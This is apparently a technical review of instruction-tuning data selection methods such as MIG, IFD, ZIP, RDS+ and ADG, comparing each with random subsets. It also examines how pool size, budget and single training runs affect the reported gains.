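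That tuning also inflates the headline result, because the searches used the same benchmarks as the final comparison. Chen and colleagues varied the number of labels, the similarity needed for an edge, and the strength of the spreading, and 55.32 was the best score in all three searches. The 14 other settings with some spreading scored between 53.63 and 54.88, with an average of 54.29. All 14 beat the random subset, which is good evidence that MIG does not depend on one lucky configuration. A typical setting beats random selection by about 2.5 points, which I think is the fairer estimate for Llama on this pool.

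ZIP and IFD, which are closer to Shannon's measures than MIG is, both score below random selection in the same Llama experiment. IFD averages 51.08, which is 0.7 points below random selection, and ZIP averages 47.44, which is 4.4 points below. ZIP does especially poorly on GSM8K (52.54, against 70.36 for random selection) and HumanEval (35.98 against 51.22), possibly because ZIP tends to select short texts, while worked solutions and programs tend to be long. Chen and colleagues tuned MIG but ran ZIP with its default settings.

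### Gains reported for other methods

Su and colleagues (InstructDiff), Dong and colleagues (GIP) and Fu and colleagues (T-SHIRT) also compare their methods with random subsets. All three methods build on entropy or mutual information.

*Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* provides a useful contrast, because its method, ADG, uses no information measure. ADG looks at how much a model's answers to the same instruction differ:

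1. The model writes five answers to each instruction, with the sampling made more random than usual.
2. ADG averages the model's internal states over each answer to get an embedding, and scales it to length 1.
3. It computes the spread D = 1 − |μ|², where μ is the average of the five embeddings. If all five are identical, D is 0.
4. It computes I, the share of the variation that lies outside the main direction. If the answers differ only along one line, I is 0.
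5. It combines the two as 0.6D + 0.4I, sorts the instructions into 1,000 clusters, and takes the highest scorers from each cluster in proportion to its size.

Like entropy, the score tends to be high when the model gives many different answers, but the calculation involves no probabilities.

The table gives the main reported results. The last column shows the number of runs used for each random-subset score. The benchmarks differ between methods, so a 4-point lead in one row is not necessarily better than a 2-point lead in another.

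| Method | Pool | Budget | Model | Random | Method | Lead | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | Tülu 3, 939,000 | 50,000 | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.81 | 55.32 | +3.51 | 1 |
| MIG | Tülu 3, 939,000 | 50,000 | Mistral 7B | 48.51 | 51.73 | +3.22 | 1 |
| MIG | Tülu 3, 939,000 | 50,000 | Qwen2.5 7B | 57.32 | 59.81 | +2.49 | 1 |
| MIG | OpenHermes 2.5, 1 million | 50,000 | Llama 3.1 8B | 44.34 | 48.21 | +3.87 | 1 |
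| MIG | X-sota, 306,000 | 6,000 | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.81 | 41.80 | +1.99 | 1 |
| InstructDiff | Mathematics, 10,000 | 1,000 | Qwen2.5 7B | 25.80 | 31.63 | +5.83 | Not stated |
| InstructDiff | Mathematics, 100,000 | 10,000 | Qwen2.5 7B | 27.94 | 29.80 | +1.86 | Not stated |
| InstructDiff | Alpaca, 10,000 | 1,000 | Llama 3 8B | 3.81 | 7.47 | +3.66 | Not stated |
| InstructDiff | Alpaca, 52,000 | 5,200 | Llama 3 8B | 7.20 | 8.01 | +0.81 | Not stated |
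| InstructDiff | Medical questions, 10,000 | 1,000 | Llama 3 8B | 46.76 | 56.42 | +9.66 | Not stated |
| InstructDiff | Code, 10,000 | 2,000 | Llama 3 8B | 40.8 | 45.1 | +4.3 | Not stated |
| GIP, GPT-4o scores | GSM8K, 7,470 | 187 | Mistral 7B | 37.76 | 42.99 | +5.23 | 1 |
| GIP, GPT-4o scores | GSM8K, 7,470 | 1,494 | Mistral 7B | 46.74 | 47.46 | +0.72 | 1 |
| GIP, GPT-4o scores | GSM8K, 7,470 | 187 | Qwen3 32B | 78.24 | 84.31 | +6.07 | 1 |
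| GIP, GPT-4o scores | GSM8K, 7,470 | 1,494 | Qwen3 32B | 87.29 | 88.78 | +1.49 | 1 |
| T-SHIRT | Alpaca-GPT4, 52,000 | 2,600 | Llama 3.1 8B | 42.99 | 47.71 | +4.72 | Not stated |
| T-SHIRT | Alpaca-GPT4, 52,000 | 2,600 | Qwen2.5 7B | 49.70 | 57.52 | +7.82 | Not stated |
| ADG | Alpaca-GPT4, 52,000 | 10,000 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 46.06 | 50.85 | +4.79 | 5 |
| ADG | WizardLM, 70,000 | 10,000 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 48.03 | 51.73 | +3.70 | 5 |
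| ADG | CoT, 100,000 | 10,000 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.65 | 45.11 | +6.46 | 5 |
| ADG | Alpaca-GPT4, 52,000 | 10,000 | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 66.76 | 69.06 | +2.30 | 5 |
| ADG | WizardLM, 70,000 | 10,000 | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 64.74 | 67.64 | +2.90 | 5 |
| ADG | CoT, 100,000 | 10,000 | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 60.13 | 62.71 | +2.58 | 5 |

**InstructDiff** has the largest single lead over a random subset, 9.7 points on medical questions. Part of that lead exists because training on the random subset lowers Llama 3 8B's score from 47.87 before any tuning to 46.76. Choosing the examples with the highest base-model entropy does slightly better than InstructDiff, so the gain does not come from InstructDiff's use of a second model.

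InstructDiff's lead over random selection is much smaller in the larger experiments. With ten times as many mathematics examples in both the pool and the budget, it falls from 5.8 points to 1.9. On Alpaca it falls from 3.7 to 0.8, mainly because the random score nearly doubles. Su and colleagues say the efficiency gains grow with scale, but their own comparison with random selection shows the opposite. The smaller lead also conflicts with the results in MIG's grid, though that grid varies only the budget, not the pool.

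Another reason for caution about the mathematics result is that Su and colleagues report two different figures for what appears to be the same setup, in which Qwen2.5 7B selects a tenth of the data for itself. The figure is 31.63 in their main results but 27.93 in a separate test of which model should score the data. They do not explain the difference. With the lower figure, the lead over random selection would be 2.1 points instead of 5.8.

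**GIP** helps most with very small budgets. Dong and colleagues tested the version with GPT-4o ratings on three models at four GSM8K budgets. It beats random selection in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 4.9 points at 2.5% of the data and 1.3 points at 20%. The same pattern holds for the 32-billion-parameter model, which is much larger than the models usually tested in this literature.

As with MIG, some of GIP's gain over random selection comes from an outside scorer. GIP leads by an average of 2.3 points across the same 12 comparisons when it uses GPT-4o's ratings, and by 1.5 points without them. Without the ratings, it also loses slightly to random selection in two comparisons and ties in one.

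The gains on Alpaca are less even. With 1,000 of the 52,000 examples, the GPT-4o version beats random selection on all three benchmarks for all three models. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it raises Qwen3 8B's score from 72.30 to 80.50, but Mistral 7B's only from 57.40 to 57.60. On MT-Bench, Qwen3 8B's score rises from 7.98 to 7.99. Dong and colleagues tested 20 of their comparisons with random selection for statistical significance, across Alpaca and GSM8K. The GPT-4o version was significantly better in six and significantly worse in none, and the other 14 were inconclusive. The version without a judge was significantly better in four and significantly worse in one. These tests account for the limited number of test questions, but not for variation between random subsets or training runs.

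They also ran FisherSFT, another method that selects for information gain. With 2.5% of GSM8K selected, it scored below random selection on both models tested, by 3.9 points with Mistral 7B and 1.7 with Qwen3 8B, so maximising a measure of information gain does not guarantee better results than random selection.

**T-SHIRT** beats random selection by 7.8 points on average with Qwen2.5 7B, but 6.8 of those points come from GSM8K, one of the eight benchmarks. The model trained on random data scores 33.13 on GSM8K, while the T-SHIRT model scores 87.19. The average lead on the other seven benchmarks is 1.2 points.

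The random subset's score looks more like a failure to answer in the expected format than a loss of mathematical ability. Training on the full Alpaca-GPT4 pool gives 77.10, and Chen and colleagues' random Tülu 3 subset gives the same base model 80.74. A selection method that prevents such failures is useful, but a better prompt or a few examples of the right format might also prevent them. With Llama, the lead depends less on GSM8K, which accounts for 2.9 points of the 4.7-point average lead. The average lead on the other seven benchmarks is 2.1 points.

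T-SHIRT improves on ordinary IFD by a modest 0.8 points with Llama and 0.7 with Qwen. Fu and colleagues also tested it on Magpie, a heavily filtered pool of 300,000 examples, where it again beat IFD. They did not include a random baseline there, which would have been useful because random selection should be hardest to beat on a well-filtered pool.

**ADG** has the most consistent record in the table, with gains of 2.3 to 6.5 points in all six comparisons. Each score is an average over five training runs, so these gains are less likely than those of the other methods to be due to a single lucky run. The gains also persist when one model selects data for another. Llama scores 50.19 when trained on Qwen's selection, only 0.66 points lower than when trained on its own.

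However, ADG is sensitive to its settings. With Llama on Alpaca-GPT4, random selection scores 46.06 and ADG scores 50.85 with 1,000 clusters. ADG falls to 46.23 with 500 clusters and 45.91 with 2,000. Using only D or only I gives less than 44. It is unclear why doubling the number of clusters eliminates the whole gain. The settings were tuned on this comparison, so the other five in the table are better evidence for ADG.

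ADG's tests also start from "Instruct" models, which are already instruction-tuned. More training on older data can make such models worse, so a higher score may mean that the selected examples harmed the model less. The Qwen results fit this reading, since training on the full dataset gives a lower score than training on a random 10,000 examples for all three pools.

### The same methods in other researchers' experiments

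A method's inventors choose its settings, and often the data pool and benchmarks too. The comparisons above also include older methods as baselines, so they show how those methods perform when someone else runs the experiment.

IFD beats random selection in 8 of the 13 comparisons from the answer-divergence experiments and the work of Chen, Su, Fu and their colleagues. It tends to beat random selection on general instruction pools such as Alpaca and lose to it on specialised ones. In Su and colleagues' experiments, it scores 2.7 points higher than random selection on Alpaca, but 3.8 lower on mathematics, 2.2 lower on medical questions and 3.7 lower on code. This fits IFD's tendency to select short instructions with long answers, though the experiments may not all use the same version of the formula.

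ZIP beats random selection in only 6 of 13 comparisons, and one of those gains is 0.03 points. The differences range from a loss of 7.1 points with Mistral on Tülu 3 to a gain of 7.7 points on medical questions.

MIG does better, but its lead over random selection is smaller than in its own paper. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, it beats random selection in five of six comparisons and trails by 0.03 in the sixth. Its average lead is 1.3 points, compared with 3.0 over the five comparisons by Chen and colleagues. IFD's average lead in the same six comparisons is 2.0 points, which puts it ahead of MIG, whereas Chen and colleagues found the opposite order. Several differences in the conditions could matter. The pools have at most 100,000 examples, the models are already instruction-tuned, all the benchmarks are automatically scored, and MIG runs with its recommended settings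 instead of settings tuned for each pool. Someone applying MIG to a new dataset would probably also start with the recommended settings, so the smaller gain may be a better guide to what they would get.

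## Does the advantage survive in pools of millions of examples?

The only gains described so far from pools of around a million examples are MIG's, in tests run by its inventors. Two other groups have tested older methods at this scale. Xia and colleagues (posted in 2024, published at EMNLP 2025) tested six methods on two large pools. Ivison and colleagues tested methods on a pool of up to 5.8 million examples and ran those same methods on a small sample of it to isolate the effect of pool size. In both studies, the scores based on cross-entropy mostly did no better than random selection, and often did much worse. The method that most clearly beat random selection doesn't use an information score.

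### Six methods on OpenHermes and WildChat

All six methods that Xia and colleagues tested are self-scoring, which means that they need no stronger outside model to rate the data. Three of them are cross-entropy ranking, IFD and ZIP. The other three work as follows:

- *LESS* looks at gradients, the directions in which training on an example would push the model's parameters. It favours examples whose gradients resemble those of a set of target examples.
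- *SelectIT* has the model rate each example from 1 to 5 under several differently worded prompts. It prefers high ratings that the model gives confidently and consistently.
- *DiverseEvol* trains the model on the examples chosen so far, adds the ones farthest from them in the model's embedding space, and repeats.

The two pools are OpenHermes 2.5, with about a million examples, and WildChat, the 440,000 English conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers used each method to select 10,000 examples and then 50,000, and compared it with five random subsets of each size. The base models were again Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The scores below are averages over BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU and IFEval, which are all scored automatically. IFEval counts twice because it has a strict and a loose version.

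| 10,000 examples | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama 3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, lowest to highest | 57.04–59.26 | 51.64–54.01 | 58.52–59.55 | 52.79–54.35 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.02 | 47.59 | 60.39 | 54.10 |
| IFD | 55.13 | 48.69 | 57.43 | 53.08 |
| ZIP | 58.76 | 52.89 | 60.50 | 54.59 |
| SelectIT | 57.99 | 51.79 | 58.72 | 51.15 |
| LESS | 55.50 | 50.79 | 53.81 | 53.52 |
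| DiverseEvol | 59.58 | 53.45 | 59.70 | 52.06 |
| Full pool | 59.73 | 57.17 | 61.65 | 54.58 |

| 50,000 examples | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama 3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, lowest to highest | 57.17–59.09 | 53.99–55.62 | 59.10–60.29 | 53.28–54.40 |
| Cross-entropy | 57.17 | 53.47 | 60.32 | 54.71 |
| IFD | 57.65 | 51.30 | 59.10 | unclear |
| ZIP | 58.72 | 52.87 | 61.25 | 53.20 |
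| SelectIT | 57.72 | 52.46 | 60.02 | unclear |
| LESS | 58.18 | 47.60 | 60.04 | unclear |
| DiverseEvol | 60.74 | 55.37 | 60.51 | 52.43 |

The three unclear results probably come from a copying error. For IFD, SelectIT and LESS on WildChat with Llama, the paper reports the same scores at both budgets, to two decimal places, on every benchmark.

In the remaining 45 comparisons, the selected subset beats all five random subsets 10 times and does worse than all five 17 times. If selection made no difference, each of these outcomes would happen about one time in six, or 7 or 8 times out of 45. Clear wins are therefore slightly more common than chance would produce, and clear losses are more than twice as common as chance would produce. Xia and colleagues conclude that no method reliably beats random selection by more than a point, and none of the six passed their significance test.

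The results for cross-entropy ranking depend on the pool. On OpenHermes, it scores below all five random subsets in three of the four comparisons and ties with the lowest in the fourth. On WildChat, it scores above all five in three of the four. With Qwen2 and 10,000 examples, the entire shortfall on OpenHermes comes from GSM8K, where the model scores 55.04, compared with at least 81.65 for every random subset and 72.40 before any tuning. On the other benchmarks combined, it scores slightly above the random average. With Llama, the same selection scores below the random average on every benchmark, so GSM8K alone cannot explain the reversal between pools.

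A more likely reason is that OpenHermes has more variety to lose than WildChat. OpenHermes mixes mathematics, code and general questions, with an average length of 354 tokens according to Xia and colleagues, so cross-entropy ranking's bias towards long responses probably favours some kinds of task over others. WildChat consists entirely of conversations with ChatGPT, which average 1,142 tokens, so favouring the longest ones still selects the same kind of data.

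ZIP shows a similar but weaker reversal. With 10,000 examples, it scores within the range of the random subsets on OpenHermes and above that range on WildChat, for both models. With 50,000 examples from WildChat, it still beats every random subset by almost a point with Qwen2, but does slightly worse than all of them with Llama. ZIP selects the same examples for both models, so knowing that a pool consists of conversations is not enough to predict whether ZIP will help.

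IFD is below the random average in all seven usable comparisons, by between 0.3 and 4.3 points.

The strongest result for selection in these tables is DiverseEvol with Qwen2, which beats all five random subsets in all four comparisons. Its lead over their average ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 points. With Llama, it falls within the range of the random subsets on OpenHermes and below that range on WildChat, where a lower HumanEval score accounts for the whole loss. DiverseEvol selects examples that are spread out as widely as possible and does not use entropy.

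Xia and colleagues had to alter some of the methods to run them on pools this large, so the tables are not equally fair to all six. LESS needs examples from the task the model is meant to improve at, but here its targets were 1,000 random examples from the pool, which removes most of the point of the method. DiverseEvol normally picks one example at a time, which would have required more than a terabyte of memory for a million examples, so the researchers had it pick each round's examples at once. IFD used 1,000 clusters for its practice run instead of 100, which seems less likely to matter. The researchers reported no changes to cross-entropy ranking or ZIP.

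They also found that the methods' gains on BBH were smaller when the data was selected from OpenHermes than from the small pools used in the original papers. This suggests that the gains shrink as the pool grows, but the small pools also differed in content, and most of them came from a single source.

### The same methods in a pool 29 times larger

Ivison and colleagues separated the effect of pool size from that of content by testing each method on their full pool of 5.8 million Tülu 2 examples and on a sample of 200,000 from it. Each method selected 10,000 examples from each pool to train Llama 2 7B.

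Their tests include IFD and two rules based on perplexity, which ranks examples in the same order as average cross-entropy. One rule takes the highest-perplexity examples and the other takes examples from the middle of the distribution. The remaining methods need a handful of *query* examples from the tasks the model will be tested on. The most successful of these is RDS+, the researchers' own variant of an older idea called representation-based data similarity. It has four steps:

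1. Collect query examples for each task, from 8 for GSM8K to 500 for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. None of them are test questions.
2. Run the queries and the whole pool through the base model, and record the vector that its last layer produces at each token.
3. Average these vectors into one embedding per example, giving token i of L the weight i / (1 + 2 + … + L). In a three-token text the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Later tokens count for more because the model reads from left to right, so only the later vectors reflect most of the text.
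4. Let the queries take turns. Each one selects the pool example with the most similar embedding that no query has taken yet, until the budget is full.

To build one dataset for several tasks, the method selects examples for each task in turn. An example's score for a task is its similarity to that task's closest query.

The table gives averages over seven benchmarks. In the first two columns, the methods that use queries select a separate set of 10,000 examples for each benchmark. In the last column, every method selects one set of 326,000 examples, the size of the official Tülu 2 mix, for all seven benchmarks. The random scores are averages of three runs, and all other scores come from single runs.

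| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | Change | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | −0.2 | 44.5 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 | −1.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | −3.8 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | −0.5 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | −2.9 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | – | not run |
| Similarity, NV-Embed | 42.7 | 41.6 | −1.1 | 45.3 |
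| Similarity, GTR | 42.1 | 46.4 | +4.3 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | +4.1 | 50.9 |

The large pool contains everything in the small one, so a rule that reliably selects good examples should do at least as well with it. RDS+ improves by 4.1 points, mostly on GSM8K and AlpacaEval. Similarity computed with GTR, a small embedding model, improves by about as much. Selection by any of the three scores based on cross-entropy does worse than random selection in both pools, and its results are worse with the large pool than with the small one. The drop for middle perplexity is small enough to be noise, but highest perplexity goes from 6.7 points behind random selection to 10.3, and IFD from 2.2 to 4.9.

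With a larger budget of 326,000 examples, IFD is still 8.8 points behind random selection, mainly because it scores 17.0 on SQuAD, where random selection scores 81.5. SQuAD compares the words of a response with a short reference answer, so a correct but wordy response can lose marks. Without SQuAD, IFD would be about half a point ahead, but only because it does well on AlpacaEval, the one judge-based benchmark of the seven.

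### Why extreme scores fail in a large pool

If the number of examples selected stays fixed, a larger pool makes the cut-off stricter. Selecting 10,000 examples means taking the top 5% of a pool of 200,000, but the top 0.17% of a pool of 5.8 million. Suppose that one example in a thousand is garbled and that garbled examples have the highest cross-entropy, so all of them are selected. The small pool has 200 of them, which make up 2% of the selection, and the large pool has 5,800, which make up 58%. A random draw of 10,000 would contain about 10 garbled examples in either case.

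Unusual sources can dominate a selection in the same way. Suppose one source supplies 5% of the pool and its scores average one standard deviation higher than the rest. If the scores within each group follow a bell curve, this source makes up about 23% of the top 5% and about half of the top 0.17%. This can do harm even if none of its examples are bad, because the model gets too much of one kind of data.

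There is some evidence of this in the large Tülu 2 pool. Ivison and colleagues found that the perplexity rule and IFD each over-select from one source. They write that the perplexity rule favours ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and that IFD favours FLAN, a collection of older language-processing tasks that mostly have short answers, but it is probably the other way round. They use the finding to explain why IFD does well on AlpacaEval, where training on ChatGPT-style data raises scores, and why high perplexity does badly there. Heavy use of ShareGPT would also help explain IFD's very low score on SQuAD.

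RDS+ also takes the top of a ranking, but it ranks examples by their similarity to real tasks, so a larger pool gives it closer matches. Ranking by cross-entropy favors text that the model predicts very poorly, and a larger pool contains stranger examples of it. Garbled text is unlikely to resemble any of the queries RDS+ uses. Taking turns also prevents one query or task from filling the whole budget.

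Choosing from the middle of the perplexity distribution avoids the strangest examples, which may be why that rule loses so little when the pool grows. But in a larger pool, the 10,000 examples nearest the middle have perplexities closer together, so the selection may become less varied.

The stricter cut-off cannot fully explain the loss, because the highest-perplexity rule already loses by 6.7 points in the small pool. The rule also loses by 7.9 points when it selects 326,000 examples from 5.8 million. That is 5.6% of the pool, about the same share as 10,000 from 200,000, so the top 5% of examples by perplexity must also have a problem.

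Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, argue that the problem is coverage. They tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on examples from three multiple-choice datasets, selected using five scores that favor harder examples. One score was perplexity, and another was pointwise V-usable information (PVI), which is related to IFD and measures how much the question helps a tuned model predict the answer. For PVI, they selected the examples where the question helped least. Random selection was competitive throughout and often the best.

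To measure coverage, Pandia and colleagues grouped each dataset into clusters by embedding. They computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of the full dataset and the selected subset over these clusters. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the subset under-represents some clusters and over-represents others. Random subsets had the lowest divergence every time. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so models trained on subsets with poorer coverage tended to be less accurate.

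These correlations probably overstate the role of coverage because they combine budgets from 1% to 75% of the data, and small size alone tends to raise a subset's divergence and lower its accuracy. The datasets are also far smaller than the pools above, so the correlations are evidence for the mechanism but not a third replication at scale. They are consistent with the OpenHermes results, where cross-entropy ranking improved by 3 to 5 points when Xia and colleagues used it to select examples from every cluster.

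### How far does the lead of RDS+ extend?

In a pool of millions, RDS+ beat balanced random selection at every size Ivison and colleagues tested, from 10,000 to 2.5 million examples. Training on 326,000 examples chosen by RDS+, about 6% of the pool, came within 0.1 points of training on all of it. With more than a million, the results were better than with the full pool. The researchers also used RDS+ to select 939,000 of the 4.8 million examples in the unfiltered Tülu 3 collection, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. The model scored 76.1, about 1.5 points above both random baselines.

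However, RDS+ uses information that cross-entropy, IFD and random selection don't, because its queries come from the same benchmarks as the test questions. To find out how much this matters, the researchers replaced the queries with prompts from elsewhere. With queries from WildChat, the score for 326,000 examples fell from 50.9 to 47.8, barely above balanced random selection at 47.5. With queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts for testing chat models, it fell only to 50.4.

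The second result does not carry over to Tülu 3, where RDS+ with Arena Hard queries scores 67.3, more than 7 points below either random baseline. The losses are large on SQuAD and on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test. RDS+ will probably help a developer who knows in advance what the model should be good at and has examples of it. Without such examples, the result may depend heavily on the choice of queries.

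RDS+ depends less on which model computes the embeddings. Ivison and colleagues selected data with eight different models and trained eight models on each selection, and the selectors' average scores ranged only from 60.5 to 63.0. Two of the trained models had 70 billion parameters, but the experiment had no random baseline, so we can't tell from it whether the lead holds for models much larger than 8 billion parameters.

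In a replication reported in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), Shu, Zheng and colleagues found no advantage. They selected 70,000 and 100,000 examples from a pool of 2 million, the released instruction data for Ling 2.0, a model family from the Chinese company Ant Group. The base model was Ling-mini-2.0, which has 16 billion parameters. Each score is an average over five runs and four automatically scored benchmarks.

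| Method | 70,000 from 2 million | 100,000 from 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.58 | 82.55 |
| Middle perplexity | 81.87 | 82.49 |
| RDS+ | 82.60 | 82.28 |
| CRDS-R | 83.26 | 83.31 |
| CRDS-W, as reported | 83.96 | 83.86 |
| CRDS-W, 512 dimensions | 83.27 | 82.00 |
| CRDS-W, 1,024 dimensions | 82.97 | 83.16 |
| Full pool | 83.25 | 83.25 |

RDS+ is 0.02 points ahead of random selection at the smaller budget and 0.27 behind at the larger one. Middle perplexity is behind random selection at both budgets. The two CRDS methods are the researchers' refinements of RDS+. CRDS-R combines compressed vectors from many layers of the model, and CRDS-W rescales the embeddings so that a few dominant directions do not determine every similarity.

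CRDS-W's reported lead of 1.3 to 1.4 points over random selection is overstated. Shu and colleagues ran it with 512 and with 1,024 dimensions and reported the better result on each benchmark, so no single training set produced the reported average. With one setting for all four benchmarks, CRDS-W leads by at most 0.7 points and in one case trails by 0.6. CRDS-R leads by 0.7 and 0.8 points with the same setting throughout, which is better evidence that some selection by similarity still helps.

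RDS+ may do worse on the Ling data because that pool had already been balanced across subjects. In the Tülu 2 collection, Open Orca and FLAN supply 94% of the examples, so selecting for seven different tasks also corrects a severe imbalance. Taking equal shares from each source achieves almost half of the lead of RDS+ over plain random selection at 326,000 examples. RDS+ also had little advantage when Shu and colleagues selected 40,000 examples from the finished Tülu 3 mix for Qwen2.5 7B. It averaged 67.65, compared with 67.64 for random selection and 66.38 for middle perplexity.

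### IFD and ZIP with a newer model

The MIG experiments, in which IFD and ZIP did worse than random selection, also used the finished Tülu 3 mix as their pool. *H-MSAE* (2026), which proposes another selection method, repeats that comparison with the same budget of 50,000 examples but a different base model, Qwen3 4B. This time IFD beats random selection, with an overall average of 56.62 against 55.54, while ZIP still does worse, with 54.23. On the automatically scored benchmarks alone, both methods score slightly higher than random selection, with 77.19 for ZIP and 76.78 for IFD against 76.35.

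The biggest change is in mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B scores 18 points lower on GSM8K with ZIP's selection than with a random subset, but Qwen3 4B scores 2 points higher. Qwen3 may depend less on the selected data for its mathematics, since it scores 83.47 on GSM8K with 50,000 random examples, slightly above the 82.87 it reaches with the full mix. If so, the quality of the selection would affect its score less.

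InstructDiff has not been tested on a pool this large. Its two largest pools have 100,000 and 52,000 examples, and in both, Su and colleagues found that the GPT-2 version of IFD did worse than random selection. InstructDiff's filter on ΔNLL should remove some of the strangest examples, but with a fixed budget, its cut-off on ΔH would also become stricter as the pool grew.

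## How do small budgets and single runs mislead?

Papers that propose a selection method often test it at only one budget and train only one model on each subset. This makes it hard to tell whether a gain would recur at another budget, or even in a second run at the same budget.

### What happens when the budget changes?

Diddee and Ippolito trained LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model from Meta, in more than 60 configurations to see whether four selection methods keep their advantage when the pool or the budget changes. The methods were IFD, DEITA, choosing the longest responses, and AlpaGasus, which keeps the examples that GPT-3.5 rates highest. The pools were Alpaca, Dolly, 88,000 examples from FLAN, and Evol, a set of 196,000 instructions that ChatGPT produced by modifying simpler ones. The budgets were 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, and the random baseline used three seeds.

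The main test used 300 of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo compared a response from the model trained on selected data with one from a model trained on a random subset of the same size. The win rates correct for GPT-4 Turbo's preference for long responses.

Only DEITA beat random selection consistently. IFD was the best of the four methods on Dolly with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a developer who ran a trial at the smaller budget would have picked the wrong method for the larger one.

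Some of that reversal may be chance. Subsets of 10,000 examples overlap heavily in a pool as small as Dolly, and the win rates at that budget all lie between about 50% and 60%. A win rate measured on 300 prompts has a standard error of about 2.9 points, not including variation between training runs.

DEITA's lead also shrinks, by "nearly 15%" between 5,000 and 10,000 examples. If that means 15% of the lead, a 10-point lead would fall by 1.5 points, too small a change to detect with 300 prompts. Diddee and Ippolito suggest that the lead might disappear at some larger budget, but they did not test one.

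Small budgets seem to magnify losses as well as gains. With 1,000 examples, the win rates against random selection ranged from roughly 20 points below an even split to 30 points above it. With 10,000, they ranged from about 15 below to 20 above.

In the appendix to the published version, Diddee and Ippolito report the opposite pattern on IFEval, with clearer gains from selection at 10,000 examples than at 1,000. They also repeated their experiments with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. The IFEval scores from LoRA showed no visible correlation with those from full tuning on the same subsets, so a trial run with LoRA may not show which selection method to use either.

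Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also compared selected subsets with random ones at two budgets. Shen fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and had GPT-4 judge the responses. The scores below are 1 plus the share of comparisons won minus the share lost, so a score of 1 means a tie with random selection.

| Pool and budget | Longest responses | Highest ChatGPT ratings | Equal draws from 100 clusters |
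|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 | 1.46 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| Alpaca, 9,000 | 1.36 | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| Dolly, 1,000 | 1.28 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| Dolly, 3,000 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.98 |

As the budget grows, the lead from choosing the longest responses shrinks, but the lead from choosing the highest-rated examples grows on both pools. Clustering improves on Alpaca but gets worse on Dolly. MIG's lead over random selection also grew with the budget, while GIP's shrank. A small budget therefore favours only some methods on some tests.

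### A theorem about shrinking gains

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) presents experiments and a proof about query-based methods such as LESS and RDS+. These methods do not use entropy, but the same question about budgets applies to them. The researchers selected between 500 and 10,000 examples from a sample of the Tülu 2 pool, trained Llama 2 7B three times at each budget, and did the same with random subsets.

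Random selection often did worse than the targeted methods at small budgets and became more competitive at larger ones. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the gap in loss between LESS and random selection narrowed as the budget grew. But Nayak and colleagues found no consistent relationship between budget and gain when they used another pool, Dolci Instruct.

Their theorem puts an upper limit on how much the best possible targeted subset can improve the test loss compared with a random subset of B examples. With high probability, the improvement is at most

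C × [c Δ B^(−1/d) + Δ √(log(1/δ) / 2B) + W(pool, queries) + W(subset, queries)]

Here d is the number of dimensions in the embeddings, Δ is the largest distance between any two examples in the pool, and δ sets the chance that the limit fails. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of examples would have to move, on average, to match another. C and c are constants.

The first two terms fall as the budget B grows, which is why Nayak and colleagues describe the theorem as showing diminishing returns. But the first falls extremely slowly. With d = 8,192, the value they use in their plot, raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 lowers B^(−1/d) by less than 0.04%. They point out that the data may effectively occupy far fewer dimensions, but even with d = 20 the fall would be only 14%. The distance between the pool and the queries does not depend on the budget.

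The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have, and a falling upper limit on the gain does not imply that the gain falls. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof, and they show the gain shrinking in only one of the two pools.

### Why might small budgets and noisy pools favour selection?

Selected data may beat random data only at small budgets because instruction tuning teaches style first. Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns nearly all it knows in pretraining, and that instruction tuning mainly teaches it how to present an answer. If so, a thousand examples in the right style could bring most of the benefit, while a random subset might need to be larger to contain enough of them. Once both subsets were large enough, the selected one would lose its advantage.

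Shen's results give some support to the idea that models learn style before other things. A model trained on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the shortest responses lost badly to one trained on the full dataset, with a score of 0.15. Shen also read 50 comparisons that the model trained on long responses had won. In 33 of them, both responses followed the instruction about equally well, and GPT-4 preferred the winner because it was more detailed. These results show that style affects the judge's verdict and that a small subset can change a model's style. That models learn style first is still a conjecture, because Shen did not measure style and other abilities separately as the budget grew.

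The common idea that a few bad examples do more damage in a small subset can be true on average only if the benefit of good examples levels off, because the expected proportion of bad examples in a random subset is the same at any size. Suppose 30% of a pool is useless. A random subset of 1,000 then contains about 700 good examples, and a perfectly selected one contains 1,000. At a budget of 10,000, the numbers are 7,000 and 10,000. If the model stops improving after 5,000 good examples, perfect selection helps at the smaller budget and makes no difference at the larger one.

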